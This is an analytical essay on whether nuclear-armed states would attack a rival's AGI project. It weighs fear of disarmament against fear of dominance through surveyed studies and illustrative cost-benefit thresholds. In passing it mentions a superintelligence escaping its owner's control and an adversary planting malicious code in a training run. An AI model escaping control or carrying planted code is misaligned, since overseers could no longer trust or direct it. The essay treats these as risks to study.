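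Russia is the essay's most relevant example. The essay suggests that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so this would strongly support the dominance view if the claim were that Russia would attack while fully trusting its arsenal. The essay does not say so, and it ends by saying that superintelligence could disrupt nuclear deterrence.

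It is also somewhat unclear how far MAIM is meant as a prediction. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about *Superintelligence Strategy*, complained that the paper kept presenting desired outcomes as inevitable. Threats of sabotage work better if everyone expects states to carry them out, so people who favour deterrence have a reason to make such attacks sound likely.

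This kind of account could become more accurate, though, if governments come to believe it. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who wrote RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), warn in a podcast about the paper against treating AGI as a race that must end with one state dominating the world. Frelinger says that countries may act unpredictably because of "self-induced fears" about what AGI will bring. A could attack because it expected to be dominated, even if B's AI would never have given B that power.

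### Stokes and strikes on Chinese datacentres

*Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report of August 2026, openly discusses a strike on a nuclear power's AI project, which policy analysts rarely do. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. The report lists five ways AGI could shift power. Four roughly match the routes above, and the fifth, loss of control, is a separate danger.

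CNAS argues that all of these advantages have limits. One is cost, because AGI has to compete with other ways of doing the same task. An AI-designed drone adds little to B's power if B cannot build it cheaply. An AI propagandist also adds little if A's citizens ignore it.

Besides its exercise on intervening against China, CNAS wants the US to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. If the US could copy China's AGI within months, it would have much less reason to bomb China's AI project.

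Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He also notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, includes his warning that bombing would cross a threshold that the US and China have never crossed. It criticises him for not considering how China would probably respond.

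Fear of nuclear disarmament is not prominent in Stokes's case. The report's executive summary does not mention nuclear weapons, and TechRadar picks out the danger that a surprise Chinese breakthrough could lead to powerful cyberweapons. When Stokes spoke about the report in public, he brought up nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that policymakers had to learn about before they could make policy for it. New military capabilities could include ways of attacking the American nuclear arsenal, but Stokes seems to think the US should at least consider strikes on China's datacentres for reasons that go well beyond the safety of American missiles.

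Stokes's report is some evidence for the dominance view, but not much. Stokes is a think tank analyst, and he recommends studying an attack, which governments do for many wars they never fight. Several headlines made his position sound more aggressive than it was. His report suggests that fear of dominance could be enough to put a strike on a list of options, but a president would still have to choose it over stealing the technology, hacking the project or accepting second place.

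Chinese state media replied with Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, which reminds the US that both countries have nuclear weapons and calls the proposal "technology containment" that has slipped into "fantasies of force". If Chinese leaders agree, Monteiro's theory suggests that even preparing for such a strike could harm the US, because it would give China new evidence that the US meant to stop China's economy from growing. Monteiro expects a state with a secure arsenal to start competing militarily in that situation.

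## The case that neither fear would lead to an attack

A's leaders might fear for their missiles, their economy and their own hold on power, and still not attack B's AI project. People who think preventive war unlikely mostly accept that a government could have these fears, but they doubt it would trust its forecasts or its plan of attack enough to start a conflict with a nuclear power.

### The RAND study of preventive war

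Burdette and Demelash give this view its most systematic treatment in a study that RAND also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They take no position on whether AGI is technically close, but ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued and the technologists turned out to be right. Their study is about AGI, while Katzke and Futerman's paper is about superintelligence.

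In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on four things:

1. what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
2. how well the available methods of preventing it would work;
3. what those methods would cost;
4. whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

The last item includes not only war but also excessive coercive demands that B might make once it is stronger. B could make those demands without interfering with A's nuclear forces, so the framework can accommodate both fears.

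Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which this pressure could lead to preventive war, and they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes passages describing what would raise it in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces.

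Burdette and Demelash think that in the extreme case leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack. Those leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. A state with a working deterrent is not at anyone's mercy in this sense, so the extreme case looks more like fear of disarmament than fear of dominance. But the list of dangerous beliefs also includes explosive growth, which would not by itself disarm a state.

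Because so much depends on what leaders believe, the estimate could change even if the technology does not. Clark points out that although people who work on AI policy want governments to understand how powerful AI may become, a government that understands this may be more willing to attack.

Burdette and three co-authors reached a similar conclusion in a separate article, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. Patell and Guest place this article, not Burdette's study with Demelash, at the low end of the range of opinion on preventive war.

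### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash's other main finding is that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which raises a question about motive.

Suppose B already has AGI and A is about to get it. If B does nothing, it loses its monopoly but keeps its AGI and nuclear forces. A's new AI would not obviously be better than B's at hunting submarines. B would therefore have little reason to attack out of fear of disarmament, at least at this stage.

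The motive looks closer to the fear of dominance, but differs slightly. B may want to keep the power that its monopoly gives it, even if it does not expect A to dominate it. That motive would be ambition rather than fear. Or B may worry that A will catch up and then overtake it, in which case B could fear that it would lose its nuclear deterrent some years later. A guarantee that the deterrent would survive would mostly remove that worry, but it would not remove the ambition.

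The finding might also have little to do with motive. A state with the only AGI might have better cyberweapons and better defences against retaliation. That would change the second and third items in the framework, the effectiveness of an attack and its consequences for the attacker, even if B were no more frightened than A. It is hard to tell from the finding alone whether a monopolist would attack because it had more to lose or because it had less to fear from retaliation.

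The finding is also a comparison of two small risks. It would hold if the chance of war were, for example, 2% in one case and 1% in the other, but war would still be very unlikely in both.

### Doubt, and the hope of catching up

An attack would expose A to serious danger now in order to avoid a loss that might never come. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that before attacking, a government would need to be very confident that superintelligence would make its owner dominant, not just accept that it could in theory, especially if its own AI was not far behind.

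Beijing may not be confident that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical of this than their American counterparts. If they are wrong, American superintelligence might take China by surprise instead of provoking an attack. Good spies would only partly prevent that surprise, since they can report what the US is building but not how it will change the balance of power.

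The case for an attack also depends on AI improving slowly enough for China to react but fast enough that the US could gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China enough time to notice and respond.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to build it. But this doubt may not last. The paper also quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who believes that already accepts much of the case for stopping a rival.

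A country that is behind may also expect to catch up. In an April 2025 essay, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the US. They thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, since a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy. Patell and Guest similarly write that adversaries may expect any American advantage to be temporary, either because they will catch up in AI or because they will find strengths elsewhere.

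Delaney doubts that China could compete with the US even if theft gave it identical models, because it has fewer advanced chips. A defender of MAIM who replied beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing a model is itself a way of maiming the rival's project, because it narrows the gap. Such attacks are close to certain under that definition, but they are ordinary espionage, which few people expect to start a war.

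### Attacks that fail or get out of hand

A might be convinced of the danger but have no good way to remove it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could stop AI development. B could rebuild a bombed datacentre, move the work elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash recommending dispersed, hardened and redundant datacentres, so that no single site is worth attacking.

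Hendrycks and colleagues reply that protection of this kind is expensive. Nobody can currently defend a datacentre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that burying one would push the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. The bunker would also be very hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Delaney agrees that computing power is still concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and adds a cheaper method. China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so, after which the US might no longer trust its own AI with military work.

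*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that sabotage could slow AI down but is unlikely to stop it for good. It also warns that a state might attack the wrong datacentre because its rival had started to hide its most advanced work. A six-month delay would be most useful to a country that is six months behind. A country with no serious AI programme would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk war.

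Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with threatening sabotage is that the target can threaten to retaliate. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government threatened nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks, and a missile strike on a datacentre would be more provocative than a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, which contradicts the view that fear of dominance would be enough to prompt an attack.

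Delaney gives two further reasons for caution. The first is that the infrastructure that runs AI is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so B could mistake a limited attack by A for the start of something larger. The second is that governments regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a datacentre as outrageous. That attitude could change quickly, particularly if the US and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

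These arguments are mainly reasons for A not to bomb B's project. A hack that quietly spoiled a training run would probably do far less damage than the 2018 review described, so the arguments give little reason to expect A to refrain from hacking B's computers.

### No clear line to enforce

A would also have to decide when to attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses how well MAIM works as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney build on that commentary in their essay, which lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and retaliation is very likely to succeed. They find that none of the seven clearly holds for AI.

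The main example is salami slicing, in which B adds some chips, trains a slightly larger model, then adds more chips. No single step looks like an act of war, and at each one A can tell itself that waiting another month will do little harm. By the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late to attack.

The defender of MAIM who replied to the essay proposed drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, which rivals could detect and disrupt while it was under way. But a project might approach that line gradually. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, and it is not obvious when such help becomes full automation.

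Delaney doubts that deterrence needs an exact line. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot. A could also show B where A's limits were by starting with small attacks and increasing them. This is a reasonable answer to whether B would be deterred, but it is less helpful to A's leaders, who still have to decide when to risk a war.

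### Delaney's 25%

Delaney has put a number on each of the three claims in the argument for MAIM:

- about 70% that China expects near-total disempowerment;
- about 60% that, if so, its attacks delay American AI by at least six months;
- about 60% that, if they do, the US backs down.

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes the three claims as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each estimate assumes the earlier claims are true.

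Delaney's 25% is the chance that China attacks *and* the US gives way. The chance that China carries out a damaging attack is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, excluding attacks that cause a shorter delay. That is high for someone who had co-written an essay arguing that mutual sabotage probably won't work. But it doesn't necessarily conflict with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, because they were assessing the risk of war, while Delaney would count a cyberattack that killed nobody.

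Delaney gives fairly brief reasons for the numbers. The 70% is based on how Delaney expects China to respond to AI: it will pay much more attention as the effects become visible, although Chinese officials may find talk of decisive advantages hard to take seriously. The 60% for an attack reflects a strong strategic case that leaders and institutions may be reluctant to act on. For the 60% for American concession, Delaney assumes that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that the US would very much want to avoid a major war.

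Delaney's 70% estimate is little help in identifying which fear would be responsible, because Delaney's definition of disempowerment covers both. Disarmament could remove the Communist Party from power or end China's rank as a great power, but so could economic decline or political subversion. Delaney also lists a superintelligence that escapes American control among the reasons for China to expect disempowerment. This danger is separate from American strength, so the 70% combines at least three fears.

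Suppose, for illustration, that the 70% consisted of a 30% chance that China expected to lose its nuclear deterrent and a 40% chance that it expected to be disempowered in some other way. If only fear of disarmament could lead to an attack, the chance of one would be 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, instead of 42%. Delaney thinks that dozens of Chinese warheads might survive an attempt to disarm China. If Chinese leaders agree, the share of the 70% that comes from fear of disarmament may be small.

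Delaney's analysis includes another reason for restraint. A decisive advantage would let the US defeat China, but a confrontation could divert resources from a booming American economy and end profitable trade, and any surviving Chinese warheads would put American cities at risk. The US might therefore leave China alone, and if Chinese leaders expected this, they would have less reason to attack first.

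### Why states might risk nuclear war anyway

Rendall and colleagues share many of these doubts. They find it hard to imagine either the US or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and cite Burdette and Demelash as well as Wildeford and Delaney. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the US risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's best AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

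A visible intelligence explosion would weaken two of the sceptics' arguments. It would remove much of the doubt about what AI can do and give a hesitant government something definite to react to. But it would not make an attack more likely to work or less likely to escalate.

The Cuban missile crisis is a mixed precedent. Soviet missiles in Cuba did not take away America's ability to retaliate, so the crisis suggests that a government with a working deterrent may still run a serious risk of nuclear war. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and he was responding to weapons aimed at American cities, whereas an attack on an AI project would target computers in the rival's own territory.

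Rendall and colleagues do not say which fear would drive an attack, since a decisive strategic advantage could bring both nuclear disarmament and wider dominance. In response to the worry that AI could disarm a nuclear power, they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. But they also suggest that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could beat them. If so, A's leaders could never be confident that their deterrent was safe, whatever their experts told them.

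Even if Burdette and Demelash are right that a deliberate preventive war is unlikely, an AI race could make war more likely in other ways, which their paper also describes. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they can planes and missiles, so two rivals might both believe that they would win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its forces. A state that feared a disarming first strike, even mistakenly, could be quick to fire in a crisis. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, an AI race could also make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

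### What players do in war games

War games give a very different impression from the RAND study. The main example is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments, such as the US and China, and technology companies, such as Google and Baidu, competing to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the lessons of 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours of play. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

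Players spied on each other and stole AI models in almost every simulated future. Companies usually sided with their own governments, so races often produced an American bloc and a Chinese one. The losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players sometimes used force before that final stage, mostly over Taiwan. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so not every race had a single winner. The facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

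Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that the runner-up in a race to superintelligence may attack. They quote the facilitators' explanation that, without a treaty protecting other countries' autonomy, deploying such an AI could look like an existential threat to every country not allied with its owner. Katzke and Futerman use this to support an argument about the loss of nuclear deterrence, but the explanation is about autonomy and does not mention nuclear weapons. A country can lose its autonomy and still keep its nuclear weapons, so the facilitators' account fits the fear of dominance at least as well. The players may also have had reasons other than those the facilitators gave, including a wish to win.

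Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game partly to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, and it puts players in a race from the start. The evidence consists of what three facilitators remember and consider important. The same facilitators ran all 43 games under broadly similar rules, so the games are not independent tests. The players were not national leaders deciding whether to risk their own cities. The facilitators found that American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. These players seem unlikely to have been better at predicting what a Chinese leader would do.

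The game and the RAND study may not disagree. Players in Intelligence Rising know from the rules that transformative AI is possible and that somebody is about to build it. Burdette and Demelash think leaders who believed this would be more likely to attack. They expect real leaders to hold back mostly because of years of doubt about whether the technology will work and the prospect of an actual nuclear war, neither of which the players face.

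## How large each fear must be before an attack pays

The sceptics and their opponents mostly agree that A's leaders would attack only if they were frightened enough. Political scientists have worked out how much fear is enough for preventive war in general, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a simple version of the answer.

### Powell's condition for preventive war

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. Powell is thinking of territory, but the prize could include trade and influence. If they fight, the war permanently destroys a share d of the prize, and the winner takes the rest for good. A's chance of winning is p today but falls to p′ once B has its AI. The discount factor, δ, is the value A puts on next year's prize compared with this year's, so at δ = 0.9 next year's prize is worth 90% as much to A.

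If A fights now, it can expect p(1 − d) a year forever. If it waits, the most B can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year B is stronger, and it only has to give A enough to stop A from fighting then, which is p′(1 − d) a year. B could promise more, but it would have no reason to pay. A steady income of x a year is worth x/(1 − δ) in total, so A fights if

p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δp′(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

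which simplifies to

(p − δp′)(1 − d) > 1 − δ.

The left side is what A gains each year by fighting before it declines, minus the damage from war. The right side is the value of B's one-year bribe, spread over all future years.

Suppose A has an even chance of winning now (p = 0.5) and a one-in-ten chance later (p′ = 0.1), with δ = 0.9. If war destroys 30% of the prize, the left side is 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.287, well above the right side of 0.1, so A fights. If war destroys 95%, the left side is about 0.02, so A does better to accept its decline. A breaks even when war destroys about 76% of the prize.

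These figures assume that B has all the bargaining power and gives A the bare minimum. In Powell's main example of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever is left after satisfying its rival. It therefore loses less from its decline, and with the same numbers, war occurs only if fighting destroys less than about 24% of the prize. A state facing superintelligence could hardly expect to set the terms, so the assumption that B has all the bargaining power seems closer to A's position.

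The result also depends on how patient the state is. At δ = 0.99, a state gains from war even if the fighting destroys 95% of the prize, because a small permanent income is worth more to it than one very good year. But this treats nuclear war as a loss of income, and few leaders would see the death of most of their citizens that way. For most leaders, the case for attacking a nuclear power therefore depends on keeping the fighting limited.

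### The threshold for a limited attack

Powell's war ends with one state eliminated. A would have a smaller aim, which is to ruin or delay B's project, and a rough calculation can show when that is worthwhile. The attack pays if

s × (q_D × L_D + q_E × L_E) > c + e × N

where:

- q_D is the chance that B's AI will disarm A, and L_D is how bad that would be for A;
- q_E is the chance that B will dominate A while A's deterrent still works, and L_E is how bad that would be;
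- s is the share of these risks that the attack removes;
- c is the direct cost of the attack, including any conventional retaliation and lost trade;
- e is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N is the cost of that war.

Dominance here covers only cases in which A keeps its deterrent, so it and disarmament are mutually exclusive. All numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose A would lose 100 from disarmament, 30 from dominance and 100 from nuclear war.

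| | Missile strike | Cyber sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed (s) | 50% | 20% |
| Direct cost (c) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of nuclear war (e) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total expected cost (c + e × N) | 7 | 1 |
| Attack pays for fear of disarmament alone if q_D is above | 14% | 5% |
| Attack pays for fear of dominance alone if q_E is above | 47% | 17% |

A missile strike halves the risk of disarmament, which A counts as a loss of 100, so the strike is worth 50 × q_D, where q_D is the probability of disarmament. That exceeds the loss of 7 from striking once q_D passes 14%. Dominance is less than a third as bad, so it has to be more than three times as likely to justify the same strike. On these numbers, A would bomb B for fear of dominance only if it thought the chance of dominance was nearly 50%, but it would hack B if the chance were 20%.

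Patell and Guest derive a similar threshold in an appendix. Their model assumes that preventive conflict always works, and a threatened state holds back as long as its chance of being exploited is no greater than the cost of conflict divided by the loss. With a cost of 7 and a loss of 100, the threshold would be 7%. It would double to 14% if an attack worked only half as well.

A 14% chance may sound easy to reach, but A's leaders have to believe several things at once. They must think that AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, that B will get such an AI before A can catch up, and that B will use it against them. If they give each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5%, which is too low for the missile strike but more than enough for the hack. (Delaney's 70% is not comparable, because it is about what China will expect and not about what will happen.)

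### How the two fears add up

Suppose A puts the chance of disarmament at 5% and the chance of dominance at 40%, and the missile strike would halve both. Halving the first risk is worth 2.5 to A and halving the second is worth 6, while the strike's downsides for A amount to 7. Neither fear alone justifies the strike, but the two reductions together are worth 8.5, so A is better off attacking.

Now suppose A protects its arsenal better and cuts the chance of disarmament to 1%. The gain from attacking falls to 6.5, too little to make the strike worthwhile. Reducing the fear of disarmament was enough to prevent the attack, even though A feared dominance more throughout.

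This complicates the test of motive. A guarantee that its deterrent would survive would stop A from attacking, so the test points to fear of disarmament. But a guarantee against dominance would also stop it, because disarmament alone contributes only 2.5. The attack requires both fears, so there is no good answer to which one caused it.

If B's AI is strong enough to disarm an unprotected A, it may still be strong enough to dominate a protected A. The four percentage points that A takes off the chance of disarmament would then be added to the chance of dominance, raising it to 44%. The gain from attacking would be 7.1, still just enough to justify a strike, and A would have to get the chance of disarmament below about 0.7% before a strike was no longer worthwhile. A full guarantee against disarmament would still remove the case for attacking, since preventing a 45% chance of dominance is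 worth only 6.75.

In this example, protecting its arsenal is also better for A than attacking, as long as protection adds less than 2.5 to A's losses. If A attacks, it loses 7 from the attack and still faces half of its original expected loss of 17, for a total of 15.5. If it protects its arsenal and the chance of dominance stays at 40%, its expected loss is 13, before counting the loss from protection itself.

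That cost can become a reason for war if it never ends. Powell describes a second path to war, in which a state finds it too expensive to deter its enemy indefinitely, even without a sudden shift in power. Eisenhower wrote to Dulles in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In a simplified version of Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy less of their combined resources than they spend on arms each period. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the cost of deterrence is again a reason for limited attacks at most.

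Protecting the arsenal does much less to prevent cyber sabotage. If the chance of disarmament is 1% and the chance of dominance is 40%, sabotage brings A a benefit of 2.6 and a loss of 1. Preventing dominance accounts for 2.4 of that benefit, so A would still choose sabotage even if its arsenal were guaranteed to be safe.

However, hacking may make a missile strike less attractive. With the original 5% and 40%, a hack reduces A's expected loss from 17 to 13.6. A missile strike that then halved the remaining loss would spare A 6.8 but cause it a loss of 7. So the strike is worthwhile if A's only alternative is to do nothing, but not once A has hacked the project. This fits the order of attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but suggests that many states would stop at covert sabotage if it worked.

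### The risk of nuclear war

The thresholds are very sensitive to the last term, e × N. An N of 100 is probably too low, because it makes nuclear war no worse for A than losing its arsenal. If nuclear war is three times as bad as disarmament, the expected harm to A from the missile strike rises from 7 to 17. A would then need a 34% chance of disarmament to justify the strike. Even certain dominance would not justify it, because halving a loss of 30 saves A only 15. The hack would still be worthwhile at a 33% chance of dominance.

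The attacker can also partly control the chance of escalation. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident at any moment, for example through a false alarm or an officer exceeding orders. Longer wars leave more time for such accidents, so wars between evenly matched sides, which last longest, are the most dangerous. If the model's settings give an evenly matched war about a 5% chance of going nuclear, the chance falls to just under 2% when one side is 90% likely to win. That would lower A's thresholds for the missile strike to about 8% for disarmament and 25% for dominance. Fear of nuclear war might therefore lead A to strike harder and faster instead of holding back.

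Schram models a dispute over something that matters to both sides but is not worth a deliberate nuclear attack. B might think its superintelligence project is worth one. A's strike would also be quick only if B didn't fight back, and B might.

More force may also mean more danger. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models nuclear crises in which using more military power raises the risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. B may have the greater resolve because it would be defending a prized project on its own soil. A might therefore choose a weaker attack, which would lower both s and e.

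*Threading the Needle* (2025), which looks at how a state can ease this trade-off, argues that a threat can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if the challenger has a limited conventional option. Such an option can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. Although the article is about forcing an opponent to give way in a crisis rather than destroying targets, the same requirement applies to A. A precise strike on a few datacentres might meet it, but a campaign against power stations and chip plants across B's territory probably would not.

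### The dispute as a disagreement about two numbers

Much of the argument between the two camps is about L_E, the harm to a state of being dominated while its deterrent still works, and q_D, the chance that it loses the deterrent.

The view that only fear of disarmament would lead to an attack amounts to claiming that L_E, the loss from wider dominance, is small. Jervis and Waltz give reasons to think it is. With the original costs, fear of dominance can never justify the missile strike on its own if L_E is below 14, because removing half of even a certain loss would be worth less than 7. To rule out the cyber attack as well, L_E would have to be below 5, which is much harder to defend. If L_E is between 5 and 14, fear of dominance could still justify a cyber attack.

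The opposing view needs a slightly larger L_E than the 30 used in the example. If A puts the chance of dominance at 40%, the fear of dominance alone makes the missile strike worthwhile once L_E passes 35, and nobody could measure the difference between 30 and 35. If being dominated is as bad as being disarmed, as some of Hendrycks and Khoja's language suggests, both thresholds are 14% and the distinction between the fears hardly matters.

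People disagree about L_E partly because it covers very different outcomes. A smaller share of world trade might score 5 on this scale, while the loss of Taiwan might score about 40 for Beijing. Members of the government might put its fall close to 100, even if most citizens would put it much lower.

q_D depends partly on what AI can technically do. If AI can't defeat a nuclear deterrent, q_D is close to zero and the case for attack depends entirely on dominance. Someone who thinks L_E is small should then expect no missile strikes. But even a small q_D can matter, since in the example above a change from 1% to 5% decided whether A attacked.

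People who doubt that either fear would lead to an attack can accept almost any value of L_E, because they mostly argue that q_D, q_E and s are low or that e is high.

### Uncertainty about shifts in power

Powell deliberately assumes that both states know how power will shift, but A's leaders would have to guess. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that this uncertainty changes when preventive wars happen. They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, not from economic growth that it does not control. If rivals can see those investments perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making them. If the state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to arm in secret until it is too late for rivals to stop it. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that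 it is arming.

An AI project combines the two cases. Large datacentres are hard to hide, but B could more easily conceal what its best AI can do, or that it is using it to hunt submarines. Companies also build AI to make money, so the balance of power could shift even if no one in B's government had intended this. In that case the threat of attack might not deter B, because B would not think it was doing anything to provoke an attack.

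Under the threshold formula, a state could attack many projects that would never have disarmed it. Suppose A bombs a rival's project whenever the chance of disarmament is above 14%, and it correctly estimates that chance at 15% for B. In 85 out of 100 such cases, B's project would never have disarmed A. For cyber sabotage, which has a 5% threshold, the figure could be as high as 95. A would still be acting rationally in all these cases, because the attack protects it against the risk of disarmament, but both states would bear the harm.

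Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the assumption that states know about power shifts in advance and has them estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than earlier models predicted. Powell's condition gives a rough idea of why. Suppose war would destroy 30% of the prize, and A sees a 25% chance that its odds of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and a 75% chance that they will stay at 0.5. A's expected odds after the shift are then 0.4, and the gain from fighting is 0.14 × 0.7, or 0.098, just short of the 0.1 it needs. A would have fought if it had been sure the shift was coming.

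The two findings are consistent if they concern different kinds of doubt. Doubt about whether superintelligence will ever transform the balance of power gives A a reason to wait, while doubt about what B is hiding gives it a reason to act, especially once A is convinced the technology works. An AI race might therefore become more dangerous as the first kind of doubt fades and the second remains.

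### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses A's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that a missile strike leads to nuclear war is 5%, but A's generals tell its leaders that it is 1%. The leaders would then put the expected harm from a strike at 3 instead of 7, and would think it worthwhile at a 6% chance of disarmament or a 20% chance of dominance. They might also overestimate what B's AI can do, or fail to notice its abilities at all.

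It also treats A as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country as a whole because winning would help it stay in power. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of keeping power if it settles peacefully and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. It has an even chance of winning, and whichever faction is out of power gets 20% of the country's resources. On these assumptions, the government prefers war to any settlement the other state would accept, as long as the war destroys less than about 19% of what is at stake. Both countries would do better with a settlement. Leaders could also be less willing to attack if they expected a failed attack to bring them down.

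Timing may matter more than anything else the formula omits. Suppose A puts the chance of disarmament at 15% and has no fear of dominance, so the missile strike has a net value of 0.5. But A expects to learn within a year whether the true chance is 60% or zero. If it waits, it has a 25% chance of learning that the figure is 60%, in which case an equally effective strike would have a net value of 23. Waiting therefore has an expected net value of 5.75, more than ten times that of attacking now. Waiting is still better if next year's strike would remove only a sixth of the danger. A should attack at once only if it expects to learn little or is about to lose its chance to attack.

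Attacking B would be less useful if A had several rivals. If half of the danger came from a third country's project, bombing B would remove only a quarter of the total danger, and the threshold for disarmament would double to 28%. A might also hope that someone else would do the bombing.

In the formula, B can also respond only by retaliating, whereas in Root's game both sides choose their strategies. When Root adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended, the two states may find reasons to cooperate to prevent the technology from spreading.

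The danger of misaligned AI can also strengthen the case for attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as a motive for sabotage, and in the formula it would be a third risk added to the other two. After A has protected its arsenal, the missile strike brings A a gain of 6.5 and a loss of 7. A 2% chance that B loses control of its AI, with results as bad for A as disarmament, would raise the gain by 1, to 7.5, and make the strike worthwhile again.

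## Whether a secure nuclear arsenal protects a state from domination

How bad B's dominance would be for A depends on how much B could do to A without provoking a credible nuclear threat. If A's arsenal deters only invasion and nuclear attack, B could do a great deal, and A has reason to fear dominance even if it is confident that its arsenal is secure. If the arsenal also protects A from most other coercion, A has much less to fear.

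### Why B might not believe a nuclear threat

If A launched a nuclear strike on B, B would probably strike back, so A would deliberately carry out its threat only if it thought the alternative was worse than losing its own cities. An invasion might be that bad, but few other losses would be. Goldstein and Salib point out that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because too little was at stake for Americans to risk a Russian strike on the United States. They describe a convention against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars between nuclear powers, so the side with stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win.

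A could partly overcome this by threatening to run a risk of nuclear war, such as by putting its forces on alert. On the illustrative scale used for the attack thresholds, nuclear war is a loss of 100 for A, and losing a disputed territory such as Taiwan is a loss of 40. A would not choose nuclear war to avoid a loss of 40. But a 5% risk of nuclear war is an expected loss of only 5, so A might well run that risk if it was likely to make B stop.

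Gradual pressure makes even this threat harder to believe. If B takes the same 40 in twenty steps worth 2 each, no single step justifies a 5% risk. A could answer each step with a 1% risk, but this is worthwhile only if it stops B at least half the time, and twenty such responses would together carry about an 18% chance of nuclear war.

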